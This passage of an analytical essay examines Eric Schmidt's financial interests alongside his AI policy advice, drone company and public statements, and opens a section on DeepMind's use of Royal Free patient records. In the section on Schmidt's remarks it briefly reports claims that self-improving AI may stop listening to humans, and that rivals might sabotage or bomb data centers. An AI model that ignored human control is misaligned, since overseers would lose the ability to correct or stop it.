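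Winters published a longer list of Schmidt's interests for EPIC in April 2022. It includes a 20% stake in D. E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund, and an investment in the software company Abacus.AI. It also includes his role as chairman of and investor in Sandbox AQ, an AI and quantum technology company. But Sandbox AQ separated from Alphabet only in 2022, so that role can't explain advice he gave in 2021 unless he was already planning to take it on. A few entries, such as his seat on a White House science council until 2017, are not investments.

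Totals of his investments are even less informative. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites another outlet's count of at least 57 AI investments by funds that he runs or has a stake in. Warren says Schmidt "and his business partners" had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. It is unclear how much of that was his own money and how many of the companies ever hoped to sell anything to the government.

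Warren concluded that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", and she was right in the ordinary sense of the term. She also wrote that the commission's recommendations "could direct funds" to him and his partners, an inference from what he owned and what he advised. Neither Warren nor Northrop showed that a recommendation led to a federal payment to one of his companies, and Northrop found no evidence that any company he invested in had received special treatment.

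### What he disclosed, and to whom

Members of federal advisory boards must report their holdings to the government. Warren explains that they must also sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that could affect those holdings, and that taking part in such matters is a crime. A contract for Rebellion Defense would be a particular matter. Advice that the country should spend $40 billion a year on AI is not obviously one, although it could raise the value of almost all of Schmidt's AI holdings. He could therefore have had a serious conflict of interest without breaking the law.

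An SCSP spokesperson told Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies or contracts and would recuse themselves if they thought there was a conflict. That is a good answer to the worry that Schmidt steered contracts to his own companies, but not to the broader worry about his AI investments, because the commissioners couldn't recuse themselves from AI as a whole.

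The public couldn't judge whether Schmidt's investments posed a conflict of interest. He filed a 38-page financial disclosure when he joined the commission, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but the government withheld every page when EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. According to EPIC, the commission also held no open plenary or working-group meetings in its first year. EPIC sued, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records. Schmidt and three colleagues nevertheless told Congress in March 2021 that they had "operated in a transparent manner" for the past two years.

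Warren asked Austin ten sets of questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waiver from the ethics rules, whether the Pentagon had asked board members to sell anything, and whether it had known about Beacon and the investments of Innovation Endeavors. Favorable answers might have cleared Schmidt, because nobody outside his own circle except the officials who held his disclosure could say how he had handled the conflict. Warren asked for a reply by January 17, 2023. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one, and Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her earlier actions that July without mentioning a response.

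### Money and meetings in China

In 2019, while Schmidt was warning that China used AI for autocratic ends, one of his foundations put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) found the investment in tax filings. Hillhouse had set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had also led an investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software China's public security ministry uses. Two years later, the final report of Schmidt's commission called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and used it as an example of what the West faced.

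The investment is embarrassing, but it doesn't support the charge that Schmidt exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit. The commissioners recommended tighter export controls and closer screening of foreign investment, which could hurt Chinese technology companies like those in Hillhouse's portfolio. If anything, the stake gave him a small reason to play the danger down. It was also tiny compared with his Alphabet shares, and it belonged to a charitable foundation.

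The foundation's investment in Chinese AI fits the accusation of hypocrisy better. Somebody who thinks Chinese AI threatens free societies might be expected to keep his foundation's money out of it. The Tech Transparency Project doesn't show that Schmidt picked the fund himself, but the foundation still held the stake years later, so he had plenty of time to notice it. The group goes too far when it suggests that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding the SCSP, which operates as a program of the same foundation, because the holding was still worth only about what the foundation had paid for it.

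The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to China in November 2019. Two months before the trip, an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, asked the commission's research director to suggest people Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity". The research director was "happy to help out". The employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. Federal rules forbid officials like Schmidt to use government staff for private purposes, so the request looks improper. But the government blacked out the names of the people who got the tasks, and the emails don't show what the commission's staff recommended.

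In Beijing, Schmidt had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI, and met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a summary by her center at Tsinghua University, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. Two weeks earlier, he and Work had warned Congress that strategic competitors would use AI to threaten Americans. The two views are compatible, and the summary comes from his hosts. Still, each audience heard the part of his opinion it would more easily accept, which is a reason to give both statements a little less weight.

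### The CHIPS Act

Schmidt's influence is easiest to follow in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in July 2022 with $52 billion for the American chip industry. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023) traces the history from 2019, when the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said he had "received input" from Schmidt on an early plan to fund technology research. In his February 2021 testimony, Schmidt asked for a 40% tax credit for building chip factories, and Congress eventually granted 25%. He told Nikkei Asia in July 2021 that the commission had "played a big role" in getting an earlier version of the act through the Senate.

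The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia, Micron and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, held nearly a million shares in the smaller Navitas Semiconductor. The Tech Transparency Project gives no dates for these purchases, and any large portfolio is likely to include some of the same big companies. But Schmidt was publicly arguing for a specific law when he wrote to The Wall Street Journal in July 2022 to call the bill "vital", and he didn't disclose his financial interest in it, which would have taken only a sentence.

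In September 2021, a month before the commission closed, an employee of Schmidt Futures incorporated America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit that planned to invest in technologies such as chips with the help of government money. Gilman Louie, one of Schmidt's fellow commissioners, became its president. According to its registration documents, the fund expected $100 million in federal contracts by the end of 2023. It told the Tech Transparency Project that it had neither applied for nor received any CHIPS Act money, and told Northrop that Schmidt had given it early charitable grants but had no role in choosing investments. So two commissioners helped create an organization that hoped to benefit from policies the commission had promoted, but it isn't clear that Schmidt himself could have made money from it.

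Some of the Tech Transparency Project's other inferences are weaker. It suggests that Schmidt may have inspired the title of the original bill, the Endless Frontier Act, because in a 2017 article he had praised a 1945 government report with nearly the same name. But the report is a landmark of American science policy, so Schumer's staff very likely knew about it without Schmidt's help.

### The case for choosing an insider

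The NSCAI's list of members shows who nominated each one. The nominators include leaders of congressional committees from both parties and two members of Donald Trump's cabinet. Republican committee chairmen chose Schmidt, Catz and Jassy. Congress evidently wanted people who had run large technology companies, and such people usually own shares in them. Schmidt's spokesperson says he volunteered his time and "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

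Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Northrop that the government cannot isolate itself from private interests and shouldn't drive away people like Schmidt with too much scrutiny. His point is reasonable, but the commission also had members from universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Congress could have heard what Schmidt knew without making him chairman. Publishing a summary of his holdings would have been even easier.

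Two people who had worked with Schmidt vouched for his motives. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who served in a group that Schmidt put together to write China policy, called him "100 percent sincere". Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology policy institute and advised the SCSP, pointed out that Schmidt could have spent his money on a yacht. Unlike a yacht, though, a nonprofit that urges the government to spend more on technology may make his shares more valuable if it succeeds.

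Schmidt wanted Google to stay in China even after hackers attacked it in 2009, and he became a leading voice warning about China only around the time he chaired the commission. Two years of briefings may have changed his mind, and he may also have found that the China argument worked in Washington. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese AI, told Northrop that there is "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities" and that he thought the United States had an enduring lead. Ding's objection deserves more attention than any list of shareholdings because it is about whether the warning was right.

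Very little of this bears directly on *The Age of AI*. The book's proposals, such as licensing, would not bring Rebellion Defense a contract. But the book presented Schmidt to the public as a guide to what AI would mean for everyone while his financial disclosure was secret. CNBC and Protocol published their findings eleven months after the book came out.

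## Eric Schmidt's drone company and its Pentagon contracts

While Schmidt chaired the commission, he had stakes in defense companies that other people ran. In 2023, the year after he met Ukrainian officials, he started one of his own. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026), he set out to build attack drones. But Ukraine more urgently needed a cheap way to stop Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that Russia was sending in waves to fly into targets and explode. So Schmidt's company turned to interceptors, which are drones that hunt other drones.

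The company began as White Stork, became Project Eagle in February 2024 and took the name Perennial Autonomy in 2026. However, The Insider's *General AI* (2026) gives the earlier name as Swift Beat, while Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, a 2026 Noema interview with Schmidt, lists White Stork and Swift Beat as two ventures. Schmidt hired engineers from Apple, SpaceX and Google, as well as Will Roper, a former Pentagon innovation chief.

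*The Age of AI* came out two years before the drone company existed, so the company can't explain what Schmidt wrote in it. But the company already existed while he and his co-authors were finishing *Genesis*, which came out in November 2024. The publisher's author note doesn't mention the company.

### The drones and their price

The company's main product is the Merops, a three-foot propeller plane that soldiers launch from a truck. It flies at up to 175 miles per hour and has a range of three to twelve miles. According to DroneXL, a trade site, a pilot steers the drone toward the target, and it then completes the interception on its own using a camera and radio sensors. This lets it keep going when jamming cuts the pilot's link. The company says the Merops has brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones since mid-2024.

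Perennial also makes the Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone that destroys other drones by ramming them and can do reconnaissance. The company's third product, the Hornet, is a medium-range strike drone.

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026, American forces faced the same Shahed drones. They spent the first week firing million-dollar missiles at drones worth about $30,000, according to DroneXL, and then turned to the Merops. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll defended the choice to Congress in April. He said a Merops cost about $15,000, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 for the Shahed it destroys, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech*.

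The comparison assumes that most interceptors hit. The defender spends as much as the attacker if it takes two interceptors to stop a $30,000 Shahed, or a little over three to stop a $50,000 one. Stopping a Shahed also saves whatever it would have destroyed, so even a mediocre hit rate might be worth paying for. But the hit rate in the Middle East isn't public, and Perennial declined to tell DefenseScoop how its equipment had performed there.

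Driscoll's figures also leave out cheaper interceptors. DroneXL reports that the Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs $2,000 to $2,500, so a Merops costs at least six times as much. The extra money buys the AI that guides the last part of the flight. Perennial therefore has a commercial interest in how much AI matters in such weapons, and Schmidt has often given his opinion on that question in public.

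### The American orders

The Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in the first days of the Iran war. At Driscoll's price, that comes to about $195 million.

Most of the other American money comes through Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that tests and buys equipment for stopping drones. Its spokesman, Scher (2026), announced a $5.2 million agreement for an improved Bumblebee in *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*. The task force awarded it on January 30, 2026, with deliveries to begin in March. A three-year agreement covering all three products followed in May. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*, gave its ceiling as $500 million and said that American forces in the Middle East were already using all three.

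The Pentagon may spend up to $500 million under this agreement, though headlines called it a $500 million contract. It places orders as it needs them and has not committed to any quantity. The agreement ends after three years, or earlier if the money runs out. The full $500 million could buy about 33,000 Merops drones at $15,000 each. Perennial would not say how many drones it expects to supply.

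European armies have bought the Merops too. Lithuania ordered 48 in April without competitive bidding, and Polish and Romanian forces have trained with it.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched Drone Dominance, a program with about $1 billion to buy cheap drones in large numbers. It tests drones and gives bigger orders to the companies that score higher. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reported that in the autumn competition for attack drones Perennial came first in "deep-strike" testing, in which operators attacked from beyond the reach of enemy defenses. The Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros, another California start-up.

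A ranking based on flight tests makes it harder to argue that Schmidt's connections won the order. But the competition may have been limited. A month earlier, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts had failed to meet a ban on Chinese parts.

### What the books say about human control

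*The Age of AI*, which Schmidt co-wrote, distinguishes two ways for people to supervise an autonomous weapon. A person "in the loop" must authorize certain actions, such as firing, while a person "on the loop" only watches and steps in if something goes wrong. The book argues that human judgment should direct the use of force, but warns that limits will achieve little if only one or a few countries adopt them. Schmidt was firmer at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where he wanted humans to have the final say.

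Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's larger fear was that machines would speed up a crisis until nobody could stop it. Their article *Machines Don't Blink* (2021) discussed the dangers of military brinkmanship in Newsweek the month their book appeared. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* compared the uncertainty the book describes with the suspicion between rival blocs before the First World War.

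*Genesis* is more hopeful about AI in war. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adapts part of the book. The essay suggests that AI might bring some objectivity to strategic decisions because it feels neither fear nor favor. But the essay also calls human subjectivity "essential for the responsible exercise of force". Almost anyone could accept that principle, including a manufacturer of autonomous drones, because it doesn't settle which decisions a person has to make.

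Schmidt was more specific when he spoke to Gardels in 2026. He expects people to be "on the loop", supervising and intervening but "not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". When jamming cuts the link to the operator, he said, a drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack alone, and "every serious military is going to choose the second option". This is a looser standard than the one he gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the ability to finish an attack despite jamming is the main selling point of his own product.

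Schmidt warned of an "asymmetry of restraint", in which a side whose drones wait for human permission loses to a side whose drones don't, and he compared it to the spread of poison gas in the First World War. He still wants humans in control of nuclear weapons, and thinks the United States, China and Russia should discuss how AI affects nuclear deterrence. His point about restraint is close to the book's warning about limits that only a few countries adopt, and he helped to write the book two years before he had drones to sell. So his stake can't be the source of the idea, although it gives him a reason to call the outcome inevitable instead of pressing for a treaty to prevent it.

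Scher, who speaks for the buyer, says soldiers using Perennial's drones keep the authority to decide on lethal force. He doesn't say whether a soldier approves every strike or only the launch.

### What Schmidt has urged, and what readers could learn of his stake

Schmidt has publicly argued for cheap drones for as long as he has been selling them. At the start of 2024, he discussed how Ukraine could catch up with Russian innovation in a Foreign Affairs essay, *Ukraine Is Losing the Drone War*. That August, he and Mark Milley, a retired general and former top US military officer, published *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* in the same magazine. Bay (2024), in *On Point*, interpreted the second essay's main theme as being that cheap drones and electronics have changed warfare, and objected that this idea was not new.

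The author note on the August essay describes Schmidt as chair of the SCSP, former head of Google and co-author of *The Age of AI*. It doesn't mention his drone company, though he and Milley were writing about the kind of weapon it made. The book helped to present Schmidt as a disinterested thinker when he wrote about drones for officials and generals, which is probably the most useful thing any of his books did for the business. A popular book about human reason is unlikely to persuade anyone at the Pentagon to order interceptors.

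By 2026 readers could more easily learn of Schmidt's involvement with drones. In February he wrote in the Financial Times that the West was not ready for the kind of war Ukraine was fighting. Charter97's report on the column, *Ex-Google Head Voices Future Forecasts After Visit To Ukraine* (2026), identified him as an investor in drone technology. Gardels told Noema's readers before the interview began that Schmidt had been heavily involved in developing military drones for Ukraine. Noema's companion article, *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, said he had founded companies in the field, but presented this as an achievement and not as a possible source of bias. Neither Noema piece mentions the Pentagon's orders.

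In the interview Schmidt urged the United States to invest in its factories and build cheaper weapons in large numbers. He complained that much military spending goes to expensive equipment designed for a different kind of war. He said Russia wants to make 1,000 Shahed drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made only 600 Patriot interceptors in all of last year. He has also said that "a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank," a line quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

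This is very close to the company's sales pitch. Inside Unmanned Systems writes that Perennial has made the cost argument since its first conversations with Ukrainian soldiers, and that senior American officials now talk in the same terms.

### Salesman or believer

The suspicious reading is that Schmidt's picture of AI in war creates demand for what he sells. That fits his essays and interviews better than his books. The first book came out too early to serve that purpose, and the *Genesis* essay discusses human judgment more than cheap drones. The orders also have a simpler explanation. Ukraine needed interceptors because Russia was bombing its cities, and the US bought 13,000 when its forces were using up very expensive missiles. Both would have wanted an interceptor like the Merops even if Schmidt had published nothing, though they might not have chosen the Merops itself, which costs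 six times as much as a Sting.

Schmidt's defenders can say that he put money behind a belief he already held. He had believed since at least 2021 that AI would transform war. But his enthusiasm for cheap drones seems to be newer, because he told Gardels that his trips to Ukraine over the past four years had "changed my mind about almost everything I thought I knew" about how wars are fought. The trips and the company began at about the same time. He probably meant what he said, since few people would start a drone company if they thought drones were a fad. But once he owned the company, changing his mind again would have cost him money.

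People with no share in Perennial make the same argument about cost as Schmidt, so readers don't have to take his word on prices. Lieutenant Colonel Pavlo Verkhovod of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade told DroneXL there was little point in shooting down every drone with interceptors that cost more than their targets. Schmidt has also claimed that small drones with trained operators caused minimal collateral damage "in the engagements I've seen." Because he sells this kind of product, that claim needs independent confirmation before readers rely on it.

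The argument that his drones mostly protect people was strong until the autumn of 2026. The Merops had saved Ukrainians from Shaheds, and the Army's first big purchase consisted entirely of interceptors. But the Ukrainians had steered him toward defense, and the Pentagon's order for 8,000 attack drones has returned the company to his original plan. Autonomy also raises harder questions in an attack drone, because one that picks the wrong target may kill people, while an interceptor that does so will usually destroy another machine. In its press release about the competition, Perennial praised its winning design for "precise, autonomous engagement". *The Age of AI* asked for human judgment because of weapons like that.

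## What Eric Schmidt has said and funded since Genesis

Since *Genesis* came out in November 2024, Schmidt has worked on drones, testified to Congress, given many interviews, paid for AI safety research and started a company that builds data centers. If he meant the book's cautions, they should have affected at least some of this.

### The cautions in *Genesis*

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt fear that people will defer to machines whose reasoning nobody can follow. They also worry about who will be in charge, and they think people could lose some of their dignity by leaving too many decisions to machines.

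MediaPost's *Former Google Chairman Thinks There May Be A Time To Unplug AI* quotes Schmidt making a similar point when the book came out. He said that companies should take advantage of AI but preserve "human dignity and values", and that doing so had become very difficult because the systems were moving so quickly.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from the book also treats the race between countries to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, as a danger. It predicts that before the first one exists, each country will fear that a rival will get it first, and it warns that this fear could itself lead to disaster.

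### December 2024: win the race, and keep a hand on the plug

Schmidt discussed the book in a December 2024 talk at the SCSP, recorded as SCSP's *Episode 1*. He began with a warning much like the book's, that "our society is not ready for this," and added that AI would arrive even faster than he and his co-authors had suggested.

He then argued that the United States had to win. A large AI company might have 1,000 people programming its AI. If it could add a million programmers that were themselves AIs, it would progress much faster, and a rival that reached the same point later would stay behind. Whoever got there first would have "a monopoly on innovation for some amount of time". He wanted a national initiative in which the government helped AI companies get energy and the companies gave the government access to what they knew.

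Schmidt's advice to the incoming administration to race faster is in tension with the book he had just co-written, which describes the race as a source of danger. He did say that winning meant staying ahead of China, not breaking it.

He had also changed his mind about China. After his last trip there with Kissinger, he had thought China was two years behind, but he now thought it was six months behind because of Chinese investment and invention. He mentioned that a company he funded was training on Chinese models because they were better than American ones. He has given roughly the same figure since. ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, a Ukrainian report from July 2026, says he put the gap at half a year, and he repeated that figure in October. If he was right each time, China did not gain on the United States for almost two years, which makes the race look less desperate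 than it sounded in 2024.

That same month, Schmidt told ABC News that computers would eventually learn and do everything on their own. "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," he said, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reports that he wanted somebody to have "a hand on the plug" and worried that a company in a hurry would skip safety tests. He also said governments would have to regulate AI, although in 2023 he had wanted them to leave that to the industry.

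These remarks are consistent with the book's concern for human control, and Schmidt had raised the idea before the publicity tour. In May 2024 he discussed when to "pull the plug" in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Noema. But the remarks are hard to reconcile with what he told the SCSP. If the first country to build self-improving AI wins a monopoly, a country that unplugs its system at that moment gives up the monopoly. Schmidt didn't explain how the United States could both win the race and unplug its system.

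### 2025: a warning against monopoly, and a request for electricity

In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that they warned a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could backfire.

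*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that tried to get superintelligence alone would threaten every other power, because it could dominate them permanently or harm them by losing control of the system. Rivals would therefore try to stop it, first by spying, then by sabotaging its training runs through cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centers. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it could deter a bid for monopoly. It also recommends that countries keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete by making their own AI chips and securing their supplies of drones.

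The paper fits *Genesis* well, since it turns the fear of rivalry expressed there into a policy, but it fits his December talk less well. Schmidt repeated the scenario in June 2025 at the SCSP's AI+ Expo, a Washington trade fair. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reports that he imagined a competitor six months behind who realizes it will never catch up and so has to consider bombing the leader's data centers. Goldman traces the doctrine to *The Age of AI*, but it comes from the March 2025 paper.

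Schmidt bases both arguments on the premise that a small lead soon becomes permanent. If so, the United States must be ahead, but a rival might attack before it is too late. He may think that the United States can lead without seeming to seek a monopoly, but a rival who believed his December talk would have trouble distinguishing the two.

In April 2025 Schmidt spoke at another SCSP event about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. "The computers are now doing self-improvement," he said, and "they don't have to listen to us anymore", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. The previous December he had said that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it could improve itself.

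The same month, Schmidt asked Congress for more electricity for AI, from both renewable and nonrenewable sources. Smith (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* that he called electricity AI's natural limit that July. In a talk at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he put the shortfall at American data centers at 92 gigawatts, about the output of 92 large nuclear reactors, according to the Singju Post's transcript. Someone can accept *Genesis* and still want more power stations, but Schmidt had also complained that AI systems were moving too quickly for people to protect their values, and more electricity would speed them up.

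In August 2025, Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They thought that nobody knew how soon AGI would come, and that the industry was alienating the public and neglecting useful things existing AI could do, while China concentrated on putting AI to work. In a talk in December 2024, Schmidt had described "a race between China and the United States for dominance in AGI". He had changed his mind, at least in emphasis, and he gave reasons for it. It was not a complete reversal, because he had also said in the December talk that China would probably be better at turning AI into products.

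The August article counts against the view that Schmidt only promotes his investments, because AI companies raise money partly on the promise of AGI. But the article was still about beating China.

### 2026: data centers, marketing and self-improvement

By January 2026, Schmidt had launched Bolt Data & Energy to develop power and data-center campuses in West Texas, as Blum (2026) reported in Fortune. In March, he wrote a commentary for the same magazine, *Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2026), about public anger over household electricity bills and the complaint that AI was raising them. He proposed that companies build data centers beside their own power sources to reduce demand on the public grid and perhaps lower costs for people nearby.

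That is very close to what Bolt offers. If technology companies took his advice, some of them might become Bolt's customers. But *Fortune* identified him as Bolt's co-founder and chairman, so readers could take that interest into account, which they couldn't do when he wrote about drones in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. Utilities and regulators can also check for themselves whether the proposal would save households money.

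*Bivši šef Google* (Dnevnik.ba, September 2026), a Bosnian news report based on the Times of India, presented Schmidt as saying that people should switch AI off once they can no longer understand it. The remarks closely match his May 2024 interview with Noema, including the prediction that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would develop their own language. The report is therefore poor evidence that he repeated the warning in 2026.

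Schmidt's public remarks that autumn were mostly optimistic. Fore (2026) reports in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* that in October he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that a company with 10,000 employees probably had a couple of thousand it didn't need. He advised companies to let them go "legally and humanely". According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, he also denied that AI is a financial bubble, pointed out that the AI company Anthropic's revenue had grown twice as fast as Google's ever did, and criticized Europe for rules that hold back its start-ups. The summary doesn't mention that he owned part of Anthropic.

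Schmidt's remark about employees is in some tension with the book's concern for dignity, though he acknowledged that companies have obligations to the people they dismiss.

After the US elections in November revealed growing hostility to AI and data centers, Schmidt blamed the industry's marketing. "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives," he told Axios, according to TechRadar's *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*. TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz replied that millions of people have used AI and can see its benefits and still be unhappy about it.

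This is an odd complaint from a man with two books of warnings to his name. *Genesis* argues that the public needs to take the dangers more seriously, although it also has plenty of hope in it. The complaint also counts against the hype charge. If Schmidt thought in 2026 that talk of danger was putting off customers and voters, he can hardly have been using it to sell AI that year. He may have thought differently in 2021, when AI companies needed investors' attention more than permission to build data centers.

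At the end of November, a social media post quoted Schmidt as saying that the gains from recursive self-improvement were "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and that it was happening "now, this month". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces the post on an investment blog, without the interview it came from. A second post there reports that Google DeepMind's chief credited self-improvement for the recent jump in Gemini models, so Schmidt isn't alone in thinking it has begun.

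The clearest tension in Schmidt's record is that he named a danger point in December 2024, said in April 2025 that computers had reached it, and then started a company to build more data centers. The quoted words don't include a call to unplug the systems, though he may have made one elsewhere in the interview, and "seriously think about unplugging" was never a promise to do it.

### Where his money has gone

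Schmidt has funded some work on AI safety. His philanthropy Schmidt Sciences set up a $10 million program that offers AI safety researchers funding, computing power and access to models at or near the most capable level. The program makes research grants and doesn't buy shares, though the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him, calls it a "venture fund". Schmidt also told the SCSP that he had helped to fund Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical proofs. Lean could make AI's mathematics more trustworthy, but he mentioned it as a way to make AI much better at mathematics, which he sees as a step toward AGI.

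The AI+ Expo had a different purpose, which was to strengthen American competitiveness. It was free, drew thousands of people and brought officials together with companies that wanted their business. OpenAI promoted a model it had installed at a government laboratory, and Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations. Goldman called soft lobbying "omnipresent" there. The organizers did leave room for doubters, since the International Committee of the Red Cross had a booth where it asked whether AI makes wars better or worse. Schmidt used his speech to ask for government money for drone makers.

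His most valuable known AI investment outside Alphabet is in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Puts Eric Schmidt's Anthropic Holding at Around 1%* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself named him as an investor in its $124 million funding round in 2021. The size of his stake is uncertain. Bloomberg got the figure of about 1% from unnamed sources, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment, and he may have sold some of his shares.

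The figure is plausible. Bloomberg's sources said he invested tens of millions of dollars when Anthropic was worth $461 million. Even $10 million would have bought about 2%, and early investors' stakes shrink as a company raises more money. A 1% stake would have been worth nearly $10 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, and $20 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors were discussing in October.

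Anthropic announced that first round in May 2021, while Schmidt was still chairing the NSCAI and six months before *The Age of AI* came out. So he had this interest when he published both books, although he couldn't have known how large it would become.

He has also invested in the AI companies Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. A transcript of his April 2025 talk, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, identifies him as the head of a rocket company, which could benefit if companies ever put data centers in orbit. The electricity he has requested would help several of these businesses. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, wants more computing power than Amazon, Microsoft and Google can supply.

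Schmidt has so far put far more of his wealth into building AI than into making it safe. The $10 million safety program is about 0.1% of what the Anthropic stake was worth in May 2026. That comparison is a little unfair, because he can't spend shares in a private company and may give much more away later. InternetUA reports that his priority now is to make money to pay for basic science.

### Would a self-interested record look any different?

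Schmidt's defenders could say he has always believed that AI is dangerous, so the United States must develop it first. Someone who believed this would ask for electricity and a national initiative, worry about China and pay for some safety research. He might also invest in American AI companies because he would want them to succeed.

But an investor who cared only about his shares would also ask for electricity and federal help, deny that AI was a bubble, complain about European rules and want better publicity. Schmidt would probably have said these things in either case, so we can learn almost nothing about his motives from them.

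*Superintelligence Strategy* is better evidence that he is sincere. A man who only wanted AI companies to grow would have little reason to argue that rivals might justifiably fear an American crash program and attack its data centers. The paper doesn't fit "get there first" very well either. Like the August 2025 article, it fits the more careful view that the United States should stay ahead without trying to shut everyone else out. But the two publications are only modest evidence, because he didn't ask his companies to give anything up in either.

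Schmidt's remarks about pulling the plug could have been much stronger evidence if he had proposed a binding rule that made companies shut down self-improving AI. Such a rule would threaten Anthropic's value and Bolt's business, so an investor would be unlikely to propose it. Schmidt has said only that people should think about unplugging such systems. He hasn't said who would decide, what they would measure, or how the United States would persuade China to stop at the same point. A warning this general doesn't hurt his investments, and he has gone on building.

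## Mustafa Suleyman's record at DeepMind

The doubts about Suleyman begin with what he ran, unlike those about Schmidt, which are mostly about what he owned. Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. After Google bought it in 2014, he led its work on ethics and its "applied" division, which looked for practical uses for its research. *The Coming Wave* asks companies to put safety and public purpose beside profit, which was part of his job at DeepMind for most of a decade.

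### Patient records from the Royal Free

In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, after doctors there approached it. Together they developed Streams, a phone app for detecting acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage to the kidneys. The condition affects 13 to 18 percent of people admitted to hospital and causes few symptoms until it is serious. A blood test can reveal it, but busy doctors might not see the result for hours, so Streams sent an alert to their phones. The alerts came from a standard formula that the National Health Service (NHS) already used. Streams still contained no AI in June 2018, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018).

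According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), the Royal Free sent DeepMind the identifiable medical records of about 1.6 million patients in October 2015. The records covered five years, and the hospital kept sending new data until September 2017. The patients didn't know and weren't asked for consent, and the hospital didn't use the legal procedure for sharing confidential records without it. The contract let Google and DeepMind use the records for more than patient care, including to improve their commercial prospects.

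DeepMind designed the app with made-up data and then checked its safety with real records. Google told the court that these checks used the records of 200 to 300 patients, while the claimant's lawyers said they used all 1.6 million. The judges didn't need to decide who was right. If Google was, DeepMind held the records of more than 5,000 people for every patient whose records it used in the checks.

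DeepMind had larger plans for the partnership. In November 2015 it received ethical approval for research on predicting kidney injury with machine learning, though Google and DeepMind say they never pursued the project. Two months later, DeepMind signed a five-year memorandum with the hospital outlining work well beyond Streams.

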